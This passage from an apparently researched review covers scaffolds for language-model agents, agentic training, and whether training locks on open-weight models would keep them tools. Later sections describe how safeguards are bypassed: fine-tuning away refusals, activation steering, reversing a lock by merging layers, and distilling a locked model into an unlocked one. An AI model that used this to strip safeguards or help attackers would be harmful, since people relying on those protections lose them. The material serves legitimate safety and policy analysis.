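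Finished products can have similar faults with particular models. When Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B on the 447 problems, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds. OpenCode ended 34 attempts because the model's reply hit the length limit, and 33 of them failed. Claude Code hit its limit in 52 attempts but prompted the model to continue. OpenCode did better with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, beating mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest problems.

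Korolev (2026), in *Fryday #8*, reports that scaffolds had large effects on SWE-bench Pro scores when researchers ran open-weight models in ten coding scaffolds. GLM-5.2's pass@1 ranged from 23.2% to 52.4%, and Gemma 4 26B-A4B's from 15.2% to 36.0%. We can't tell from these scores whether the weakest scaffold was badly designed or badly connected. But a scaffold's rank with one model was almost uncorrelated with its rank with another (−0.05). A broken scaffold should have done badly with every model, so some of the low scores probably came from particular pairings of model and scaffold.

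Unequal tools are another source of large gaps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. The scaffolds were a ReAct loop, one that wrote a plan and then carried it out, and one with separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing. On the harder questions, the best scaffold for Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher than the worst, excluding attempts affected by a software fault between the scaffold and the model. When those attempts were counted as failures, the gap was 14 points. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points.

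The two planning scaffolds had a web search tool, whereas the ReAct loop had a browser that the model had to operate itself. This difference must explain some of the gap on questions that need a lot of searching. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, and a scaffold that asks for a written plan may partly replace the missing reasoning. Liu and Han saw signs of this. When they turned off reasoning in a Qwen model, mini-SWE-agent lost 11 points on the hard problems, while Claude Code and OpenCode gained slightly.

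The scaffold also matters more when the context window is small. Liu and Han cite a study in which a program for managing the history nearly doubled a small model's score when the window held only 20,000 tokens. People who run models on modest hardware may well face similar limits.

### Which varies more, models or scaffolds?

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached the conclusion most favourable to scaffolds. Their 2026 analysis used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on several agent benchmarks. After controlling for price and benchmark, they found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in accuracy than the choice of model. In some cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost.

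The leaderboard typically runs each model in one general scaffold and one made for the particular benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the results therefore depend heavily on a single baseline, the general scaffold, in which the model has to write Python code for every action, including a web search. They also warn that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks. Controlling for price probably makes scaffolds look more important relative to models as well. Stronger models tend to cost more, so a calculation that accounts for price first attributes part of the difference between models to price.

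Specialised scaffolds can contain material from the test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a finding that one of the official scaffolds for τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, loads worked examples that overlap with the benchmark's test tasks. Small samples also make scaffolds hard to compare. In the same paper, changing the scaffold raised GPT-4o's score from 40% to 67% on only 15 tasks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and chance variation between runs was about 13 points.

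How much of the variation in scores comes from scaffolds also depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose three models would solve 60%, 61% and 62% of a benchmark in an average scaffold, and the choice of scaffold can raise or lower each score by 3 points. Most of the variation then comes from scaffolds. If the models would instead solve 30%, 50% and 70%, nearly all of it comes from models, even though the scaffolds have the same effect.

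*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that scaffolds can matter more than models, but it used three models chosen for their nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard. One of them, GLM-5.1, scored between 52.5% and 65.5% depending on the scaffold. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared models and scaffolds across many benchmarks and found that the range between models was 5.2 times the range between scaffolds.

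Public leaderboards are also hard to interpret because many teams test only one combination of model and scaffold. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analysed 166 runs of coding agents and at first attributed 53% of the variation in ability to models and 38% to scaffolds. However, 39 of the scaffolds had run with only one model, so it was impossible to tell whether their good scores came from the scaffold or the model. Among runs where every model had been tested in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models, models accounted for 81% of the variation and scaffolds for 14%. The remaining 5% depended on the particular pairing.

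A scaffold can also improve between submissions. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that scores for the same model on the SWE-bench leaderboard differed by a median of 15.6 points between scaffolds. But three submissions of one company's agent, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 198, 277 and 314 of 500 problems, so differences between scaffolds on the leaderboard partly reflect how long each team kept working.

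### Do weaker models gain more?

micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, looked at 13 models that the software company Ramp had run both in their own scaffolds and in a generic one that offered only a command line. Claude Fable 5.2 lost 0.4 points in the generic scaffold, and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 3.4. GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model, lost 9.8. Overall, models with higher scores on an index of general ability lost less.

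The pattern is suggestive but loose. The index explained about 30% of the variation in losses, and the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance. Muse Wonder lost 0.8 points and GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8, although their index scores were nearly identical.

An experiment by Naresh Jain, described in *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), suggests that a weaker model may gain from a more detailed scaffold. Agents had to build a small online service and pass 178 tests, with ten attempts in each condition. With only the written brief, GPT-6 Sol succeeded every time and GPT-6 Luna three times. Jain then added precise specifications, worked examples of how to handle failures, and instructions for checking the work against them. With these additions, Luna succeeded every time. Sol still did too, but used 10.5 times as many tokens as before.

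Even Luna's rejected attempts had passed at least 144 of the tests. The model could do nearly all of the work but kept missing details, such as the exact name of a setting. The additions made an existing ability reliable, though only on one task. Part of the help was information rather than software.

The gap between scaffolds was largest for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models in the study, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. A very weak model may gain too little from any scaffold to earn full credit. In sample runs from *Harness-Bench* (2026), Gemma 4 never earned full credit in any of seven scaffolds, while GLM Flash, a stronger model, earned it in 25% to 50% of runs. A scaffold probably helps most when the model can already do most of the task.

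### Models trained inside one scaffold

Nearly all the models in these comparisons already had agentic training, so the results measure what a scaffold adds after that training, not what it would add to a model without it. A trained model may work in much the same way whichever scaffold it is in. Liu and Han compared which files an agent edited in two attempts at the same problem, using a score of 1 for identical sets. Pairs of runs scored 0.80 in the same scaffold and 0.79 in different scaffolds, but 0.74 with different models. If 100 lines of Python can get the same performance from a trained model as a commercial product, a developer gains little protection by keeping the product secret.

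Training can also tie a model to the scaffold it learned in. Much of the public training data for models fine-tuned for software work comes from one scaffold, OpenHands. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested four such models, along with the two they came from, on SWE-bench Verified. The figures are pass@1 percentages, and each starting model is listed above the models fine-tuned from it.

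| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (starting model) | 29.0 | 8.0 | 18.4 | 23.2 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 37.6 | 8.4 | 44.2 |
| SERA-32B | 54.2 | 26.4 | 35.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 15.6 | 26.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (starting model) | 25.2 | 14.0 | 27.6 | 26.8 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7 | 20.4 | 35.8 | 46.0 |

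Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes models more sensitive to the scaffold. Measured in points, it does. The Nebius model scores 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, while the model it was fine-tuned from scores only 11 points lower. The case is weaker when the drops are measured as proportions. Qwen3-32B's score in mini-SWE-agent is 28% of its OpenHands score, a smaller share than for any of the three models fine-tuned from it. Fine-tuning also raised the score in 15 of the 16 combinations of fine-tuned model and scaffold. The exception was SWE-Lego in OpenCode, because OpenCode couldn't read the format of the model's tool requests.

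The paper calls the starting models "untrained", but they had already been post-trained, as "Instruct" in one of the names indicates. The table therefore can't show how much a model without post-training depends on its scaffold. The eightfold differences between log formats suggest that such a model depends on it a good deal more than these models do.

Some models work only in the scaffold they were trained in. *Orchard* (2026) found that Scale-SWE, which solves 64% of SWE-bench Verified in its own scaffold, produced only invalid output in any other. The paper's own model, trained on trajectories from two scaffolds, solved 20.1% of tasks in Kimi-CLI, a scaffold it hadn't seen in training, where another fine-tuned model solved none.

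How a model was trained matters too. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) tested two versions of a 30-billion-parameter model in a scaffold that neither had trained in. The version trained to imitate recorded attempts made a valid submission 17.7% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the version trained in the paper's practice environments.

A training lock would stop a builder from retraining a model to suit a new scaffold. The builder could instead run the model in its original scaffold if that is publicly available, as OpenHands is. If the only problem is the format of the model's tool requests, as with SWE-Lego in OpenCode, a short program that translates them might be enough.

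## What agentic training adds

Researchers measure what training adds to an agent by comparing a model's performance in the same scaffold before and after training on agent tasks. The training usually combines imitation of successful attempts with reinforcement learning.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Imitation starts from another agent's successes:

1. A stronger model, or a person, attempts a set of tasks while the scaffold records each trajectory.
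2. A test or a judge picks out the attempts that succeeded.
3. A training program adjusts the weaker model's weights to make the recorded thoughts and actions more likely.

If $c_t$ is the input to the $t$-th call and $a_{t,j}$ is the $j$-th token of the recorded reply, the loss for one trajectory is

$$-\sum_t \sum_j \log \pi_\theta(a_{t,j} \mid c_t, a_{t,<j})$$

The sum covers only the text the model has to write. In the online-shop example, training would make the model more likely to request the rounding-up edit after the 21-item test fails, but it wouldn't teach the model to predict the test's output.

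The choice of training examples strongly affects how well the model performs. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* compared two sets of examples for fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve competition maths problems with tools. One set contained written solutions with some steps replaced by tool calls. The other contained complete records of real tool use, including failed attempts and changes of plan. On the AIME 2025 problems, the model's average score over 32 attempts was 3.7% after training on the edited solutions and 29.8% after training on the real records.

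In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts. The most common version for agents is GRPO:

1. The model attempts the same task several times, often eight.
2. A check gives each attempt a reward $r_i$, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The program compares each reward with the group's average $\bar r$ and divides by the standard deviation $s$, which gives the attempt's advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \bar r)/s$.
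4. It adjusts the weights to make the model's text more likely in attempts with a positive advantage and less likely in the others, with a cap on how far one update can go.
5. The next round of attempts uses the new weights.

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. All the text in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training reinforces any mistakes in a successful attempt along with the repairs. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

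Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an unsuccessful attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 SWE-bench problems, where the only reward came from passing the tests. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared sets of 951 programming tasks. A screening model had failed every try on 73% of the tasks in a random set and solved 13% every time. Training on that set did not improve performance, but training on tasks that the screening model had solved in one to three of four tries did.

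Imitation can supply the early successes that reinforcement learning builds on. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to use live websites, with and without a short round of imitation first. Reinforcement learning raised success on the hardest tasks by 22.3 points after imitation and by 2.3 points without it.

### Before and after in the same scaffold

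Du and colleagues trained separate copies of one open-weight model in three coding scaffolds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, trained a smaller open-weight model in SWE-agent. The web agent in *OpenWebRL* used a ReAct-style loop with a browser, and its scores are averages over the WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web and DeepShop benchmarks.

| Starting model | Scaffold | Training | Test | Before | After |
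|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | OpenHands | Reinforcement learning, 2,699 tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Claude Code | Reinforcement learning, 2,699 tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 62.4% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | OpenCode | Reinforcement learning, 2,699 tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 57.2% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-agent | Reinforcement learning, 512 tasks | 397 problems from SWE-bench Verified | 57.2% | 62.6% |
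| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | Browser loop | Imitation, 412 trajectories | Three web benchmarks | 39.3% | 52.0% |
| The same model after imitation | Browser loop | Reinforcement learning, about 2,200 tasks | Three web benchmarks | 52.0% | 68.4% |

The coding gains are modest. Those in *LEGO-RL* are probably slightly high, because Du and colleagues report each run's best score on the test itself. Zhang and colleagues used a separate set of 100 problems to choose which version to test and averaged three runs, so their gain of 5.4 points is more trustworthy.

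That gain also depended on checking the training tasks carefully. Zhang and colleagues had two language models look for hidden tests that rejected correct fixes, and confirmed each suspected fault by running an alternative fix. Training on 512 unchecked tasks raised the score on SWE-bench Verified to only 60.2% and brought no gain on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. With 512 checked tasks, the score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 53.8% to 56.2%.

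Training made a much larger difference to the web agent. The 4-billion-parameter model outperformed its teacher, the 235-billion-parameter model that generated the 412 trajectories and averages 62.3% on the same benchmarks. The main reinforcement learning run took about 300 GPU-hours on Nvidia B200s.

All these models had already been post-trained, and that earlier training probably accounts for most of the Qwen3.5 models' ability as agents. The base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 39% of SWE-bench Verified in an adapted version of OpenHands, while the post-trained version solved 64% at the start of Du and colleagues' experiment. The setups differ too much for an exact comparison, but the developer's post-training seems to have added far more than the 6 points from the extra round of training.

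For a model at that stage, another round of training raises scores about as much as switching to a better scaffold. Before the extra training, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 6.8 points higher in OpenHands than in OpenCode. The training added 5.8 to 9.4 points, depending on the scaffold, and narrowed the gap between OpenHands and OpenCode to 3.8 points.

Written procedures can also be useful training data, alongside agent trajectories. In *SPT*, Sun, Li and Cheng (2026) trained base models on 38,040 public skill packages, which contain the same kind of written procedures that Memento-Skills puts into a prompt. After identical fine-tuning on tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the packages averaged 53.5% on four tool-use benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for one trained on the same amount of text from agent trajectories and 28.5% for one trained on neither. These benchmarks largely test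 parts of an agent's job, such as choosing the right tool, so the result may not carry over to long tasks.

### New ability or better use of old ability?

As with a better scaffold, a higher success rate after training may mean that the model can solve new tasks or only that it succeeds more often on tasks it could already solve. Researchers distinguish these cases by comparing pass@k before and after training, with many attempts per task.

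In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from, using problems in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt or a few at each problem, but the starting models did better when both had many attempts. The starting models could also already produce the kind of reasoning that the trained models used. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models find correct answers more efficiently without teaching them new ways to reason, and that it often narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning.

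An agent might be different, because each tool result gives the model information it can use in its next step. Yue and colleagues suggested training with many rounds of interaction to overcome the limit they had found. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning and another by imitation on the same 200 questions, then gave each copy and the original model 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five searches per attempt.

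Some test questions needed chained searches. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model must first find out who the director is. The starting model solved 77 of 100 such questions at least once, and the copy trained by reinforcement learning solved 81. The trained copy solved five questions that the starting model had not, and missed one that the starting model had solved.

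Zhai and colleagues take this as proof that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do, but six changed questions are too few to support that. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur with probability

$$\frac{2\,(1 + 6)}{2^6} \approx 0.22$$

Failing 64 attempts also doesn't prove that a model can't answer a question, because a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 53% chance of failing all 64.

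The comparison between the two training methods gives stronger evidence. Nine of the chained questions were solved only by the copy trained with reinforcement learning, and one only by the copy trained by imitation. The same calculation gives $2(1 + 10)/2^{10}$, about 0.02. However, the imitation examples were poor. Zhai and colleagues built them from a template in which the agent searches for one correct page, then the other, and answers, with no failed searches. After this training, the model tried an average of 15 different search sequences per question across its 64 attempts, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 after reinforcement learning. The patched maths solutions also did badly, so the problem may be this kind of example rather than imitation itself.

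Reinforcement learning slightly lowered the model's single-attempt success rate on the chained questions, from 36.3% to 33.5%. This doesn't fit the view that such training mainly improves reliability. On questions whose two searches could be done in either order, the single-attempt success rate rose from 18.6% to 27.8% with reinforcement learning and to 39.8% with imitation.

The trained model solved five questions that the starting model had missed. On all five, the starting model's first search had found the fact it needed, but the model then repeated the first question in other words, wrote a second query that missed the right page, or picked out the wrong name. The trained model copied the right name into its next query. The starting model had already had instruction tuning and could write a search query, so training improved how it used the results.

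Other experiments found larger gains. *KARL* (2026) trained GLM 4.5 Air to answer questions by searching documents. After three rounds of training, the model's best score in two attempts was higher than the starting model's best in sixteen. On another benchmark, it learned to solve questions that the starting model had failed sixteen times, even though it had not trained on those questions. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that training raised the chance of at least one success on four kinds of task, however many attempts they allowed. With eight attempts, Qwen3-4B's success rate on database queries rose from 33.5% to 46.0%.

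Some failures that seem to show a lack of ability are caused by faulty tests. Of the unchecked tasks that Qwen3.5-9B never solved in eight attempts, 74% had a hidden test that rejected correct fixes. In one case, the model went from zero successes to seven out of eight after Zhang and colleagues added one sentence stating a requirement that the test checked but the task had left unstated.

The line between ability and reliability is also less clear than the dispute implies. Language models normally give every possible sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so with unlimited attempts any model would eventually solve any task that text can solve. In practice, models differ in how many attempts they need, and on long tasks a small improvement at each step can greatly reduce that number.

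### How errors add up

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, the agent makes a mistake on 5% of them, and any mistake that it doesn't repair ruins the task. If it repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes, the chance of success is

$$\big(1 - 0.05\,(1 - r)\big)^{50}$$

Under the formula, an agent that repairs none of its mistakes succeeds about 8% of the time. Repairing 32% of them raises this to about 18%, and repairing 64% raises it to about 40%. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B made a valid new edit after a failed test about 32% of the time before post-training and about 64% afterward, though a valid edit isn't always a correct one. The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent and that repairs take no extra work, which may not hold in real tasks.

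The benefit of better repair grows with the length of the task:

| Steps | Success if the agent repairs 32% | Success if the agent repairs 64% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 83% |
| 50 | 18% | 40% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 2.6% |

In 64 attempts at the 200-step task, the weaker agent would have about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once, and the stronger agent about 82%. A tester would probably report that the weaker agent lacked the ability, although the two differ only in how often they repair a mistake. Repeated attempts with a good check can make up for low reliability at 50 steps, but at 200 steps the weaker agent would need about 700 attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

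Zhu and colleagues tested whether training improves single steps or recovery from mistakes. They put Qwen3-4B and its trained version in the same situations and compared their next actions. The trained version chose the better action in only 46.8% of situations in a programming task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a small grid game. When the researchers inserted a mistake first, those shares rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. When the models continued from the mistake, the trained version completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original model. In FrozenLake, it completed 51.3% of the games, compared with 38.6%.

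Recovery takes extra turns, so the trained model's advantage depended on having enough of them. With the full number of turns and eight attempts, it solved 59.0% of the programming tasks, compared with 48.3% for the starting model. With a quarter of the turns, it solved 29.2%, compared with 34.0% for the starting model. Zhu and colleagues largely fixed this weakness, which came from how they had first trained the model, by varying the turn limit during training. This raised the trained model's score under the tight limit to 38.1%.

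In Du and colleagues' OpenHands run, by contrast, training improved the agent's checking much more than its recovery from failed commands. Among attempts in which a command failed, the share that went on to solve the task rose only from 63.9% to 66.8%. The share of attempts in which the agent reread a file after editing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%, and the agent looked at about seven files before its first edit instead of three or four. Their model was larger and started out much better at software tasks, so it may have learned most of what it could about recovery before this round of training.

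### Which habits can a scaffold supply?

Of the behaviors that agentic training adds, checking is the easiest to supply from outside the model. After each edit, a scaffold can automatically run the tests and put the changed passage into the model's input. A model that rereads its edits in 74% of attempts would then see them in every attempt. This works well for software, where tests exist, but less well for tasks such as comparing hotels, because the scaffold has no simple way to check whether the agent has read the price correctly.

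Stopping an agent at the right time is also easy without training when a passing test can end the run. Otherwise, someone or something has to judge whether the work is done. Yang and colleagues found that training cut the web agent's average attempt from 14.0 steps to 8.9 while its success rate rose. A step limit would also shorten attempts, but it would cut off some that were about to succeed.

Keeping track of a goal depends on both the scaffold and the model. The scaffold in *OpenWebRL* keeps all of the model's earlier reasoning in the model's input. When Yang and colleagues retrained the model without that reasoning, its success rate fell by 9 to 24 points, depending on the benchmark. A frozen model can also benefit from seeing its earlier reasoning, but it still has to use that reasoning to choose its next step.

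A frozen model can manage a web task while a trained copy of it operates the pages. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on about 3,100 short trajectories, most of them showing a single skill, such as dragging a slider or filling in a form. Its success rate on single skills rose by 24.9 points on websites it hadn't seen, but this gain didn't carry over directly to whole tasks. They then added the original Qwen3.5-4B, with no extra training, as a planner. It broke each task into short instructions, passed them to the trained copy one at a time and decided when the task was finished. Together, the planner and the training raised success on whole tasks by 19.4 points on unseen websites.

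Recovering from errors is the hardest trained habit to replace with a scaffold. A scaffold can alert the model that something has gone wrong. *OpenWebRL* gave its agent short messages when, for example, a page hadn't scrolled or the typed text didn't match, and training and running the agent without them lowered its success rate by 5 to 8 points. But the model still has to work out why the action failed and what to try instead. The base models in ASAP often failed to do this even when they could see the test's output. Rules written in advance don't cover unforeseen failures, and restarting the task from an earlier point only gives the model another chance to avoid the mistake.

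## Whom a training lock would stop

The case for releasing a locked model as a tool is a short argument:

1. The model can do dangerous work on its own only after further training.
2. The lock prevents that training.
3. So the released model stays a tool.

The lock probably would not stop a skilled attacker from training the model, because Rosati and colleagues proved that such a person can undo any lock that works by slowing training. Even with a lock that nobody could break, whether the model stayed a tool would depend on how much training it already had at release.

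### Three releases under an unbreakable lock

The table compares the same model's pass@1 scores on SWE-bench Verified using a scaffold alone and after training that a lock would block.

| Release | Example | Scaffold only | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 19.6% |
| Chat model | Qwen3-32B | 29.0% | 50.5% to 54.2% |
| Trained agent | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 64.0% | 70.4% |

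Qin et al., Thangarajah et al. and Du et al. each measured one row. They used different scaffolds and different amounts of training, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

A user who scaffolds the base model gets an agent that fixes about one bug in 14 per attempt and fixes none reliably. A lock would prevent that user from doing the quick round of fine-tuning that more than doubled the score, and any reinforcement learning after it. The claim that dangerous autonomy needs further training is most plausible for base model releases. But people mostly download base models to train them, so a lock would also remove the main reason for releasing one.

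The chat model is a harder case. Its post-training included some practice at calling tools, and in a good scaffold it fixes more than a quarter of the bugs. A lock would prevent its user from raising that by another 20 points or so. On some tasks the loss would be much larger. In Su and colleagues' tests, a general chat model failed almost every question in BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, while a base model of the same size did far better after fine-tuning on search trajectories. A lock could therefore leave a chat model nearly useless for web research even if it can still do some programming.

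A lock would also help preserve a chat model's refusals, which may be the most useful thing it does for such a model. In one of Rosati and colleagues' tests, ten steps of fine-tuning undid the refusals of a small unlocked model and pushed its harmfulness score above 70%. But Casper and colleagues point out that people can also tamper with a model by steering it, which changes its internal activity while it runs and needs no training.

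If a model was trained as an agent before release, the user has an agent from the first day. A training lock would stop the user from gaining a few more points of accuracy, specialising the model for a particular website or codebase, or using the easiest way to remove its refusals. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 already have agentic training, so locking models like these would not stop people from using them as agents.

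In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. These techniques include further training for specific tasks and using extra computing power while the model produces its output. A lock blocks only the further training.

### When an unreliable agent is enough

Supporters of locks can reply that an agent which usually fails is not much of a threat. Small errors add up over a long task, so nobody can leave such an agent to work alone for a week. Opponents can answer that an attacker needs only one success and can keep trying. Who is right depends on whether the attacker can recognise a success and on the consequences of a failure.

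Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure has a probability $d$ of ending the whole effort, for example because a bank notices and blocks the attacker. If the attacker otherwise keeps trying, the chance of eventual success is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}$$

With $d = 0.2$, an agent that succeeds on 10% of attempts has about a 36% chance of eventually succeeding, and one that succeeds on half its attempts has an 83% chance, so a lock that kept the agent at 10% would give real protection. On a private test machine, $d$ is zero and both agents eventually succeed. The lock then only delays the attacker, who needs ten attempts on average instead of two.

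The formula assumes independent attempts, unlimited time and a reliable sign of success. These conditions nearly hold for someone looking for a flaw in a downloaded program, but not for someone moving through a company's live network, because each failure there may set off an alarm.

A skilled criminal can also supply the error recovery that the model lacks by watching the agent and stepping in when it gets stuck. A lock would therefore hamper people without such skills more, since they depend on the agent to do the whole job.

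### One unlocked copy

A lock that skilled attackers can undo might still protect against casual misuse.

With open weights, however, casual users can benefit from the work of capable ones. Most people who want a model without safeguards download one that somebody else has altered instead of training their own. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that hosting sites struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. If one person undid a lock, trained the model into a better agent and uploaded the result, everybody else could use that agent without having to undo the lock themselves.

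Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Spectral Deformation is especially easy to undo for anyone who recognises it. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can restore the original matrix by combining each inserted layer with its neighbour.

A lock could still delay the first altered copy, and hosting sites could use that time to prepare. It could also keep people from accidentally weakening a model's refusals through ordinary fine-tuning.

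### Teaching a second model

An attacker can also leave the locked weights alone and use the model as a teacher, a method known as distillation:

1. Run the locked model in a scaffold on tasks that have a reliable check.
2. Keep the trajectories that succeed.
3. Train a different, unlocked model to imitate them.

Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who have the resources for distillation from their threat model, the list of attacks that the lock is meant to resist. But distillation doesn't always take much data. Yang and colleagues' web agent imitated only 412 of its teacher's trajectories. A locked model that succeeded on 7.4% of attempts would need about 5,600 attempts to produce 412 successful trajectories. These would come mostly from easy tasks, so a second model trained on them would learn less than it would from a strong agent's.

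A downloaded model can teach more than its text alone, because anyone who holds the weights can read the probability of every possible next token. If the teacher gives token $v$ probability $p(v)$ and the student gives it $q(v)$, the student can train to reduce

$$\sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

which is zero when the two agree. Suppose the teacher's next token decides between searching by email, searching by phone and giving up, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A single written reply shows the student only one of these choices, while the probabilities show how good the teacher considers all three. If the student starts at 20%, 30% and 50%, its loss is about 0.50, and training moves it towards the teacher's preferences. This simple version requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. A hosted service can withhold the probabilities, but a developer who releases weights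 cannot.

Distillation is worthwhile only if the locked model is better than the unlocked ones, because otherwise the attacker can download an equally good unlocked agent. A lock on one release therefore adds little protection while other developers publish models of similar ability without locks.

### The older argument about tool AI

People were arguing about whether a tool could be kept from becoming an agent long before language models could run commands. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of a research group concerned with AI risk. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it for the user to follow or ignore. Karnofsky thought much more capable AI could work the same way. He also observed that some programs have an "agent mode",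 as IBM's Watson did when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* On this account, the same program can be a tool or an agent depending on how people set it up, which a lock on the weights doesn't control.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete tools because they can act at once, without waiting for a person to act on their advice. Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. A training lock would prevent anyone from updating a model's weights based on what it did, but users would still save time by letting it act.

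Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from many separate services, each with a bounded task, without needing a single agent with broad, long-term goals. This gives developers a reason not to build such an agent, but a user could still connect several services in a loop.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions with probabilities instead of pursuing goals. The design aims to prevent a model from developing goals of its own during training. It offers less protection against a person who supplies a goal, because that person could ask the model which command is most likely to achieve it, have a program run that command, and ask again with the result.

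Scaffolds have largely confirmed Karnofsky's remark about agent mode. The remaining question for a developer who wants to release a tool is how well the model will perform when somebody switches that mode on.

### Other ways to limit agents

Leaving agent data out of pretraining directly affects what a scaffold can do with a frozen model, because a scaffold can use only the abilities that the model has. Filtering out that data may also take little computing power. According to Casper and colleagues, the filter that O'Brien's team used on biology documents took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

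The ability to act over many steps, however, is harder to filter out of training data than knowledge of biology. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science or engineering than for general tendencies, such as toxic language. A developer can delete files labelled as agent trajectories, but bug reports and programming tutorials also show people trying something, reading an error and correcting it. Removing those too would make the model worse at helping with code. Some of the ability would remain if the developer deleted only the labelled files. Qin and colleagues' own 30-billion-parameter model, which is not the base model in the table, solved about 10% of SWE-bench Verified before it was trained on any trajectories.

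The best use for a lock is probably in combination with filtering. Filtering would leave the model a poor agent, and the lock would make it harder for others to train it into a better one. Nobody appears to have tested the combination against agentic training.

Hosted access gives the developer more control. Customers can still build scaffolds, but the developer can watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. The drawbacks are that customers have to send their data to the developer and outside researchers can't examine the weights.

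Casper and colleagues also discuss arrangements between hosting a model and releasing it openly. A developer could publish most of a model and keep some layers on its own servers. The two parts would have to communicate for every token, which would slow the model down, and attackers might reconstruct the missing layers. A developer could also release the model in encrypted form and require users to have the developer encrypt their inputs. Current methods can do this only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far smaller than any model in the agent tests.

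Limits on tools and permissions work for any model, whatever its training. A shop can let an agent look up orders but require a person to approve refunds above $100. Somebody who intends harm will write a scaffold without such limits. Only controls on the systems the agent tries to use, such as a bank's second confirmation for large transfers, can restrain that person. These controls also slow down honest customers.

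### What European rules count

European rules on general-purpose models treat training and scaffolding very differently. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of such a model must document it and respect copyright, among other duties. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) say that somebody who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

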